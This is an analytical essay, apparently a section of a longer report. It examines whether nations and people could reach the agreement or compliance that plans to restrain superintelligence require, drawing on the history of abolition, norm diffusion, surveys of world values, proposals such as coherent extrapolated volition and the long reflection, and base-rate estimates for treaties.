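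Kaufmann and Pape conclude that domestic politics mattered most and that persuasion from abroad had almost no effect. They probably give too little credit to the enslaved people who rebelled. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831, and the planters' savage response to it, disgusted much of the British public shortly before the vote on emancipation. Their study also covers only one country, chosen because it had paid more for a moral cause abroad than any other, so it shows that a country can do this but not how often countries do.

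Persuasion, then, worked mainly on British voters, and Britain used money and force on other countries. This could give supporters of an AI treaty some hope, because a small, committed group won over one powerful government, which then pressed others to comply. But the pressure worked mostly on weaker countries. When Britain claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag in 1841, the United States objected and Britain backed down. In 1845, Britain had to suspend a search agreement because of anger in France. If an American government became convinced that AI was dangerous, it would face a similar problem with China.

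### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is an influential account of how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread between countries. It divides a norm's life into three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned to protect wounded soldiers and the medics who treated them. His efforts led to the first Geneva Convention.

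In the second stage, many governments adopt the norm in quick succession, often without much pressure from their own citizens. Their leaders want to win other countries' approval, fit in, or think well of themselves. Finally, the norm becomes a habit, and people stop arguing about it. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the second stage rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage held a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but it took until 1930 to win the vote in twenty countries. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. Sixty governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

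If this account is right, slow progress at first is only weak evidence that a movement for AI restraint will fail. The account also suggests that campaigns to spread a norm do best when they defend equal legal rights or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. Finnemore and Sikkink use this to explain why the movement against alcohol failed, even though many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery or for women's votes. The extreme harm that people fear from superintelligence has no victims yet and its causes are hard to picture, though a serious accident could change that.

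The theory is better at describing past successes than at predicting new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can say in advance exactly how many states are enough, or explain why the tipping happens. Any norm that reached nearly every country must at some point have reached a third of them, so finding that point afterwards is little evidence that it caused the rest to follow. The rapid spread of women's suffrage after 1930 also had other causes. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945 under American occupation, and India adopted universal suffrage when it wrote a new constitution after independence.

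Which countries accept a norm matters as much as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that their opposition may even have helped the bans gain support. A ban that major powers reject can still work for weapons that many countries possess, because each country that gives them up saves some lives. It works less well when a few countries hold all the weapons. More than seventy countries, over a third of the world's total, have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear powers has. A norm against superintelligence that spread everywhere except the United States and China would have the same weakness.

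Governments can also abandon a norm they have accepted. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the land-mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

### Whether the world's values are converging

Surveys are a better guide to what people believe than treaties, which show what governments are willing to sign. The largest source is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. In 2024 the psychologists Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the answers it had collected up to 2022 from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each of 40 questions about values that the survey had asked in every round, they measured how widely the average answer varied between countries.

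Countries had grown further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Variation rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

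Most of the widening came in the earlier rounds. Among the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the gap did not change significantly in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries also grew more alike, so the world seems to be dividing into regions with increasingly distinct values. The main divide is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

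This seems to count against the view of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel that economic development pushes societies in a common direction. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they argue that people who feel secure and independent come to care more about individual freedom and less about discipline and conformity.

Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, applied the idea to attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce. They argue that people value freedoms more when they have the means to use them. Longer lives, smaller families, more schooling and higher incomes all help, but acceptance of sexual freedom rises only if religion also loses some of its influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of the 50 societies they tracked, and fell by that much in only five.

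Societies can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Inglehart did not expect such gaps to close. A review of the 2005 book, *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, quotes the view that value systems are moving in the same direction but "have not been converging". In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, Talhelm (2026) writes that Inglehart thought societies were on "parallel trajectories". Parallel trajectories would keep the gaps the same size, so Jackson and Medvedev's results do count against that part of the theory.

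The widening could be temporary. The countries that are already most liberal have tended to change fastest. *The Dynamics of Democracy, Development and Cultural Values* finds that values favouring personal freedom spread most rapidly where economic development and democratic rights are both well established. These countries will eventually have little room left to change, and the others might then catch up. The slowdown after the 2000s would fit this explanation, but so far Jackson and Medvedev have found little sign of it in Asia and Africa, where average support for these freedoms has stayed roughly flat.

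Newer research supports both sides. Talhelm argues that wealth lets people act on values they already hold, and compares modernization to water on a seed. Chinese provinces with a history of rice farming tend to have closer family ties than wheat-growing ones, and the link between rice farming and measures such as three-generation households rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. China has only about thirty provinces, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

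Education may have the opposite effect. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70 percent of those countries, people with more education held values closer to American ones, while higher income showed no such link. In *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, Welzel describes a shift towards freer values from one generation to the next in most regions of the world, and he expects change to continue as older people die. Even if it does, replacing a generation takes decades.

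People in the same country also disagree. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used a computer program to sort survey respondents from 105 countries into two groups with similar political views. The groups disagreed mainly about cultural issues. In less developed countries the more conservative group was usually the majority, while in more developed countries the two groups were closer in size. The study compared different countries, so it doesn't prove that development causes people to divide more evenly, but it gives no reason to expect a richer world to be more united.

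These differences matter little to AI plans that rest only on shared interests, but they are much more damaging to plans that need people to agree on what a good society is, for instance to decide what a superintelligence should try to achieve.

### Changing values on purpose

Governments have sometimes tried to change their citizens' values. The Soviet Union promoted atheism for about seventy years, closing churches and teaching children that religion was false. By 1991 only 31 percent of Russian adults called themselves Orthodox Christians. The Pew Research Center found that 72 percent did by 2008, although few went to church regularly. Either many people had hidden their beliefs or the campaign's effect wore off once the state stopped enforcing it.

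Gentler methods can change behaviour without changing many minds. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied Rwandans who listened for a year to a radio drama about reconciliation after the genocide. Compared with people who heard a programme about health, they became more willing to speak up and cooperate, and their sense of how others expected them to behave changed, but their personal beliefs hardly did. This is mildly encouraging for plans that only need people to behave better.

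The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed something more drastic, which they call moral enhancement, in a 2008 paper and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. A thousand distant deaths do not upset anyone a thousand times as much as one. These limits mattered less when people had only simple tools. Now a few people could kill millions with an engineered disease, and limiting climate change requires sacrifices for strangers and future generations.

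Moral education has not fixed the problem in thousands of years, so Persson and Savulescu want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would supplement it by strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. In the 2008 paper, they suggested that a safe treatment should be compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who most need it would be the least likely to volunteer.

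The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, without which doing right deserves little credit. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who would never commit murder is no less free than someone who is tempted to. That seems right if a treatment only makes people kinder and leaves them able to choose. Harris's other objection, that good conduct depends more on clear reasoning than on stronger feelings, is harder to answer. Sympathy is partly why people favour one crying child over thousands of distant strangers, and more of it might make that bias worse.

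Experiments on changing moral behaviour with drugs have also had disappointing results. In a well-known experiment from 2005, people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted strangers with more money, but a larger study in 2020 did not find the same overall effect. Dutch experiments found that oxytocin made men favour their own group. In a 2010 study, the antidepressant citalopram made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. Some philosophers would call that a moral improvement and others a mistake. To choose a treatment, people would therefore have to settle some of the moral disagreements it is supposed to remove.

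Moral enhancement is also poorly suited to weakest-link problems. If one reckless person can cause a catastrophe, treating 99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 80 million untreated. A programme could instead treat only the few people who control the most powerful AI systems, but they would have to agree to it, and those who agreed would probably not be the main worry. A compulsory programme would need a government that people already trusted to decide what counts as good character. Persson and Savulescu argue persuasively that human instincts are poorly suited to modern dangers, but they offer no workable way to fix this soon.

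### How long moral change takes

The table shows how long four moral campaigns have taken to change the law. Changes in conduct have usually taken longer.

| Campaign | Start | First national success | Nearly every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending slavery | 1780s | Haiti, 1804 | 1981 |
| Votes for women | 1848 | New Zealand, 1893 | 2015, when Saudi women first voted in local elections |
| Ending the death penalty | 1764, when Cesare Beccaria published a famous book against it | Venezuela, 1863 | Not reached; China, India, Japan and the United States still have it |
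| Banning land mines | 1992 | Belgium, 1995 | Not reached; the United States, Russia and China never joined |

Opinion can move faster within one country. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2023. That is extremely quick for a moral question, but the change took 27 years and left more than a quarter of Americans unpersuaded.

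Worldwide change is far slower. In Alexander and colleagues' data, acceptance of sexual freedom rose by an average of 0.10 over about 17 years. At that pace, Bangladesh, which scored 0.03, would need about 130 years to reach Sweden's present score of 0.80.

Estimates of when AI might surpass people at nearly everything range from about a year away to 2040 or later. 2040 is fourteen years away. Of the four campaigns in the table, only the one against land mines won its main victory within fourteen years, and it did so without the largest military powers. Parliament was still voting down British abolitionists' bills fourteen years after they founded their national committee in 1787, and no country let women vote in national elections fourteen years after the Seneca Falls convention.

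News travels faster now, and AI might help people understand one another's arguments. But the same tools would be available to anyone who wanted to stir up conflict or defend the race to build superintelligence, so it is hard to say whether they would make agreement more or less likely.

A campaign to win over one government has a better chance of finishing in time than a campaign to win over the world. The British abolitionists got from their first committee to the 1807 act banning the slave trade in twenty years, even though war with France set them back for much of that period. They did it without converting the whole country. Ending the trade in other countries took another sixty years and the world's strongest navy.

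## Whether people would agree after further reflection

People's current disagreements may be a poor guide to what they would think if they knew more and had longer to reflect. Some plans for superintelligence therefore rely on a consensus that does not exist yet but that people might reach. In coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would agree on, whereas the long reflection would give people time to work this out themselves.

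### Coherent extrapolated volition

Two decades before MIRI drafted its treaty, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would see that Fred's request does not match what he wants. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision and the wish for the diamond his volition.

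The AI would model everyone's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed.

Predicted wishes can be unreliable in three ways. A prediction has high "spread" if it could easily have come out differently. It has high "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other, for example if they would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are today.

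If people's predicted wishes conflicted, the AI would consider how strong and settled each wish was, as well as how many people held it. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Where the answer depended on choices people had not yet made, the AI would keep their options open. If the predictions were too chaotic to use, it would call a programmer or shut down safely. The designers could try the steps in another order, but if that also produced nothing coherent, the project should fail, because humanity would have no coherent wishes for the AI to follow.

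Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake, but not filling their lives with it. Later in the paper, he doubted whether such rules belonged in the starting design, because a need for broad agreement could make a poor design hard to replace.

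Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because one of them has the facts wrong. Also, the hatreds of opposing groups tend to cancel out, while the goodwill of someone like Gandhi, who loved everyone, adds to other people's. But he took seriously the possibility that only 20 percent of people would be kind, and that the other 80 percent might approve a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create conscious minds and torture them. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

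This plan doesn't require people to agree on values today, but it does depend on a great deal of trust. Yudkowsky hoped that including everyone would give rival groups less reason to fight over the AI. He asked what he would want al-Qaeda to do if it were building one, and concluded that he should follow the same advice. But a rival government would have to believe that the builders had really used the fair procedure, which it could not easily check. Individuals would also find it hard to check an AI's claim that their wiser selves disagreed with them. Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests.

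### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a slower, three-phase approach in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then hold a long reflection on what to do with its future, and only then carry out its conclusions. According to *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord hopes for a final answer about which future would be best. If reason cannot settle the question, he would look for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives".

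William MacAskill described a similar idea in 2018 interviews, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. Since humanity might last for billions of years, this would be like one person spending a few minutes choosing a career. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* gives other suggested lengths, from centuries to millions of years.

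The long reflection could succeed even if people's views never converged, because compromise is an acceptable result. But it would need extraordinary compliance, since nobody could settle distant galaxies or otherwise commit humanity to one path while the debate continued. For the reflection to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, the worldwide risk of a breach could be only about 1 in 95,000 each year.

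Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson object that making humanity safe would already require irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and changes to human abilities, which are the questions the reflection is supposed to answer. This is a strong objection to a plan that keeps the two phases separate, but people could still reflect on some choices while making others. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, adds that if careful and compassionate people end up in control of the future, most of the worst outcomes will already have been avoided. Relying on their wisdom does little to help in cases where they never gain control.

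MacAskill's more recent proposal, "viatopia", is less rigid. Robert Wiblin describes it as a state from which society can steer itself towards something good without first choosing a destination. MacAskill compares this to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a way of making decisions and left later generations to experiment. The comparison also illustrates a danger, because the constitution written there protected slavery.

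AI might make a much shorter reflection possible. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that AI-assisted thinking could achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000. A five-year reflection with a breach risk of about 2 percent a year would still have a 90 percent chance of finishing, which makes it far more practical than Ord's centuries-long one. But people would then depend on AI for much of the thinking.

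People disagree about how far to rely on AIs for moral judgement. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that can change their values in response to moral arguments. In 2018 MacAskill said that simply telling AIs to work out what is right and do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He wanted AIs to provide arguments and people to make the judgements, with any transfer of power happening gradually. His caution seems justified as long as nobody can distinguish an AI's discovery of a surprising moral truth from a persuasive mistake.

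### Why more time might not bring agreement

In those interviews, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He has since become more doubtful. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask whether to expect "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that most people with power reach the same moral view, that the view is right, and that they are significantly moved to act on it.

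The last condition requires people to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because they believe it is best, but would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, does not meet it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume reasonably good conditions, in which humanity has survived and no early decision has made the best futures impossible. Many readers of their drafts thought that, under such conditions, even a world dictator would have a good chance of discovering what was best and doing it.

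The argument's first premise is that few possible futures are nearly as good as the best ones. A world without poverty or disease might be wonderful and still achieve only a small part of the value that is possible. If so, people could agree on almost everything and still lose most of that value through one mistake, such as being wrong about which digital minds can suffer.

The second premise is that present agreement is weak evidence of deeper agreement. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. One person may think a good life consists of pleasure, and another that it consists of getting what you want, yet both favour curing malaria. If technology could redesign minds, the first might aim for a state of constant, uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might see that as a terrible waste.

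People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the American government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their present agreement with other Americans began with coercion, so it is weak evidence of what people would conclude if they reflected freely.

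People have also done little reflecting so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from one spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because it leaves out conversation. People who reflect together can correct one another and may give weight to the conclusions of others who seem equally thoughtful. Yudkowsky included growing up together in his proposal partly for this reason. But talking could also lead everyone to the same wrong conclusions, so it helps more with widespread convergence than with accuracy.

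The third premise is that past moral progress may not continue. People today judge history by modern values, so history would look like progress to them whatever those values were. The causes of the change may also be temporary. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars, because industrial economies rewarded those values, or because trade encouraged conformity. Economies could stop rewarding them once machines do all the work. Surveys also show that countries' values have moved apart overall since the 1980s.

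Some of the most important future questions also concern beings who cannot campaign for themselves. Enslaved people rebelled and women organised for the vote, but farmed animals have no way to organise a protest. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Engineers may one day create digital servants that never complain, even when their lives are going badly.

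The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away only about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of that income. This is some evidence against the idea that wealth will make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves. Future billionaires might also prefer acquiring more, such as whole galaxies, to giving more away.

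### The dilemma

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument does not depend on whether there are moral truths. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes, and antirealists deny this. Forethought presents a problem for each view.

If moral realism is correct, there are moral truths for people to converge on. But there is no obvious reason why truths that hold equally for humans, aliens and AIs would match what humans like, so they may seem strange or even repellent. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. If they do, people may avoid learning truths that would demand sacrifices, much as some dread a lecture about giving to charity. If they don't, people may accept the truth and ignore it. For example, some people were horrified to learn about the slave trade and still did nothing.

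If antirealism is correct, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, because what is right for a person depends on what that person would want, perhaps after ideal reflection. But people may disagree about what ideal reflection involves. They may differ on whether to give up strong intuitions for a simpler theory, or whether to accept an argument's conclusion even if doing so would make them someone they would not recognise today. On this view, no independent fact determines which method is right, so there is nothing to make them reach the same conclusion.

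Even two people with the same moral theory can reach very different conclusions. Suppose Ana and Ben are both classical utilitarians, who think the best future contains the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Advanced minds could have a vast range of experiences that no human has had. If antirealism is true, no fact settles how good those experiences are, and human preferences are far too vague to lead Ana and Ben to the same choice.

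A hypothetical example shows how much disagreement after reflection could matter. Suppose Ana thinks experience X is worth 100 units for each unit of energy and Y is worth 1, while Ben thinks the reverse. If they devote all their energy to X, Ana considers the future perfect and Ben thinks it has 1 percent of its possible value. If they split the energy equally, each thinks the future has about 50 percent of its possible value. With ten people who each favour a different experience this strongly, an equal split lowers that figure to about 11 percent.

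The result depends on how much the ten people value one another's favourites. If each thought the others' favourites were 90 percent as good as their own, an equal split would give everyone 91 percent of the value they would get from having everything their own way. The antirealist half of the dilemma is therefore strong only if the first premise is true and small differences in taste make a huge difference to value. People who mainly want a pleasant life for themselves and their neighbours may have much less to disagree about.

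The realist half is more speculative, since nobody knows how alien the moral truth would seem. Perhaps anyone who had one of the best experiences would recognise its value and want others to have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but would not rely on it. They accept that convergence is more likely if realism is true, and they recommend acting mainly as though broad convergence were possible, partly because there would then be much more value to gain. They still conclude that convergence is unlikely. MacAskill roughly estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of its possible value. That estimate also allows for compromise between people who never agree.

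### Better facts and better advice

Optimists can reply that many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because one expects families to pressure sick relatives into it and the other does not. If they had reliable evidence about the consequences, they might agree on the law. People also make reasoning errors that they would admit once somebody pointed them out. A superintelligent adviser could help by providing the evidence and pointing out the errors.

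There is some evidence that good arguments can change people's minds. In a 2024 study by the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues, over 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, these were beliefs about facts, which evidence can refute, and most participants were only partly persuaded.

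However, people often keep a moral view after losing a factual reason for it. In a Californian survey from the 1970s, the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross found that most supporters of the death penalty said they would still favour it if it deterred murder no better than life imprisonment. Many had probably cared more about retribution than deterrence from the start. Better evidence would change some people's minds, but it would also reveal moral disagreements that factual arguments had hidden.

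Decades of careful study have not yet led professional philosophers to agree on even a basic moral theory, although they share much of the same evidence and spend years looking for errors in one another's reasoning. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, the three main kinds of moral theory each attracted about a third of the philosophers who answered. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of some rival theories lead to the same principles, but few of his colleagues were convinced. Nick Bostrom has suggested that humans may simply be bad at philosophy. If so, superintelligent advisers might succeed where philosophers have failed.

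Advice also helps only people who want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After years of studying ethics, that person might conclude that a stranger needed the money more, but few people would want to act on that conclusion now. Even willing listeners may struggle with an argument that requires far more knowledge than they have, as a Sumerian priest would with an explanation of online privacy.

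The advisers may also be flawed. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse notes that AI is easier to train in subjects with many undisputed correct answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might therefore learn to tell people what they want to hear. If each group trained an adviser to please its own members, better technology could make the groups more confident in their views without bringing them closer to agreement. Good advice could remove a substantial part of today's disagreement, but probably not enough to make people aim at the same best future.

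### Does moral history follow the truth?

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives a more ambitious reply in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, arguing that people have become more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct. He uses "liberal values" to mean that people are moral equals, that each deserves respect, and that needless violence and coercion are wrong.

Huemer points to changes on many issues. Archaeologists and anthropologists estimate that violence caused 10 to 30 percent of deaths in many early or small-scale societies. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments abolished slavery and judicial torture, women gained the vote, and empires gave up their colonies. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the time Huemer was writing.

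He then argues that the usual alternatives cannot explain this pattern. Evolution is too slow, since racists did not suddenly begin having fewer children in the 1960s. If each change had a separate cultural cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook. Liberal values also oppose the loyalty to one's own group that evolution and tradition would favour. He thinks the simplest explanation is that people gradually discovered the truth, just as scientists in different countries came to agree about the age of the Earth.

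Huemer is right that so many related changes need a common explanation, but it could be something other than moral truth. According to Inglehart and Welzel's modernization theory, people who feel secure and have the means to run their own lives tend to value freedom more, which could affect attitudes to women, punishment and democracy at the same time. Huemer rejects a genetic version of this idea, partly because rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal, but modernization theory does not need a special gene. Rising security, schooling and smaller families can change how whole societies live, which an aristocrat's private fortune did not do.

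Power explains part of the pattern too. Britain used its navy to end other countries' slave trades, and Japanese women gained the vote under American occupation. People may also have extended rights because they could no longer explain why a rule that protected them should exclude others. An antirealist can accept this reasoning, since it relies only on values that people already hold.

The trend is also less steady than it appeared. Huemer thought democracy looked likely to spread across the world, but V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted more autocracies than democracies in 2024, for the first time in about twenty years. A moral realist can treat this as a temporary setback, like a period when scientists lost ground to superstition, but the more setbacks the theory allows, the harder it is to test. Scientists can check their theories against experiments, and mathematicians can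 check one another's proofs, but people who disagree about morality have no similar test that both sides accept.

Even if Huemer is right, his evidence would not be enough to support the most ambitious plans. He expects values to converge over centuries or millennia, and the values he describes are very broad. Ana and Ben could both believe in equality, dignity and peace and still disagree about which experiences should fill the galaxies.

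### Agreeing on what to avoid

People might still agree to prevent a catastrophe even if further reflection would not lead them to agree on the best future. Suppose ten people rank 1,000 possible futures, 100 of which end in human extinction. Each person could put a different future at the top, and all ten could still put those 100 at the bottom.

Moral differences make it hard to agree on the best future, but they matter much less when the goal is to avoid extinction. A hedonist wants people to survive so that they can be happy, a Christian may believe that human life is sacred, and a patriot wants the nation to continue. They support avoiding extinction for different moral reasons, which makes their agreement an overlapping consensus, and most of them also have a self-interested reason because they want to live. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction when he proposed that an AI should need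 less agreement to prevent an outcome than to create one.

The consensus against catastrophe is not quite universal. Some philosophers think life contains so much suffering that it would be better if nobody were born, and a few people would welcome AI successors that replaced humanity. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that people who want a recognisably human future and people who want "worthy" successors both hope to avoid obvious disasters, but may disagree deeply about what should follow. Agreement also weakens as the meaning of "catastrophe" widens. Nearly everyone would reject extinction, but some people would welcome a permanent world government that enforced their own religion.

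Missing the best future is very different from suffering a catastrophe. Moorhouse points out that a world could achieve a tiny fraction of its possible value and still be far better than today's. Another contributor to the thread would rather keep improving society than aim for one narrow ideal that it will probably never reach. People who agree can accept most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism about convergence and still be hopeful about the future.

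People can agree that extinction is the worst outcome and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a government gives 100 points to building superintelligence first, 60 to a mutual halt, 10 to a rival's victory and 0 to extinction. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that humanity survives, such a race is worth 82 points on average. It will then prefer the race unless it puts the risk of extinction above about 27 percent. If it thinks it has only an even chance of winning, it will prefer the halt whatever the risk of extinction. Two governments that assign the same points can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about the odds.

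The number of people who must cooperate matters too. A minority with good values might make part of the future excellent, especially if it can trade with others. But if one reckless developer could cause extinction, everyone else's good values would not be enough to prevent it. Avoiding extinction may therefore require much wider compliance, even though it requires much less agreement about what is good.

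## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Sceptics often dismiss AI plans that need very wide compliance because the world has never achieved anything like it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Governments have never reached the kind of agreement the plan needs.
2. They have had many chances to reach one.
3. This case is no easier than the earlier ones.
4. Governments will therefore probably fail again.

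This is a sensible way to forecast. A builder who has finished every job late will probably finish the next one late too.

Whether an agreement is unprecedented depends on how the sceptic describes it. Every UN member has joined the ozone treaty, so near-universal agreement has happened before. The better-supported claim is that no great power has given up, by treaty, a technology it considered decisive and could not replace.

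A record of failure also means little unless governments had real chances to succeed. Nobody walked on the Moon before 1969, but for nearly all of history nobody had a rocket. Similarly, the fact that no government banned superintelligence in past centuries is not evidence that governments can't ban it.

The argument depends most on the claim that AI is no easier than the earlier cases. Someone who accepts all the history can still reject the conclusion by pointing to a relevant difference, such as the possibility that a superintelligence would escape its owner's control. The claim is also hard to defend together with the claim that governments have had many chances, because a sceptic can collect a hundred failures only by including disarmament conferences and trade talks that have little in common with AI. Counting only close matches may leave just one failure, the Baruch Plan.

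### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a run of failures into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

No success in 10 trials gives 1/12, or about 8 percent. No success in 100 trials gives 1/102, or about 1 percent.

The rule assumes that before the first trial, every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A rate of *p* produces *n* failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes the high rates less believable. The estimate is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how well each one explains the failures:

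∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Laplace's rule rightly never treats an event as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. But with no trials at all it gives 50 percent, which is far too high for a demanding treaty. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a common alternative that starts by giving more weight to very high and very low rates. After ten failures it gives 4.5 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 8 percent.

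Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. His rule suits cases where nothing is known except the count of past outcomes, but people know a good deal about why treaties succeed or fail.

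The estimate depends much more on which cases count as comparable than on whether one counts in years or decades. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1). In the 80 years since the Baruch Plan, no great power has given up a decisive technology by treaty. The chance of such an agreement in the next ten years is 10/91, or 11 percent, if each year is a trial, and 1/10, or 10 percent, if each decade is.

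### Choosing the comparison

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. It is unclear what an Englishman with tuberculosis should expect. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many groups, and the groups can have very different base rates.

A treaty to ban superintelligence also belongs to many groups. The table applies Laplace's rule to four of them.

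| Comparable cases | Successes | Trials | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proposals for great powers to give up a decisive weapon (the Baruch Plan) | 0 | 1 | 33 percent for the next proposal |
| Years since the Baruch Plan | 0 | 80 | 1 percent for the next year |
| Efforts to limit a dangerous technology (the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol) | 2 | 4 | 50 percent for the next effort |
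| Early global campaigns against a human disease (hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria and smallpox) | 1 | 5 | 29 percent for the next campaign |

None of these estimates deserves much trust. The 33 percent estimate comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption, because a single failure barely changes it. The 1 percent estimate counts a year in which nobody negotiated as a failed attempt. The 50 percent estimate counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success, although the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. It also relies on famous treaties, which leaves out most failed talks because they have been forgotten. The disease campaigns were weakest-link problems, but no government wanted smallpox to keep spreading among its own people.

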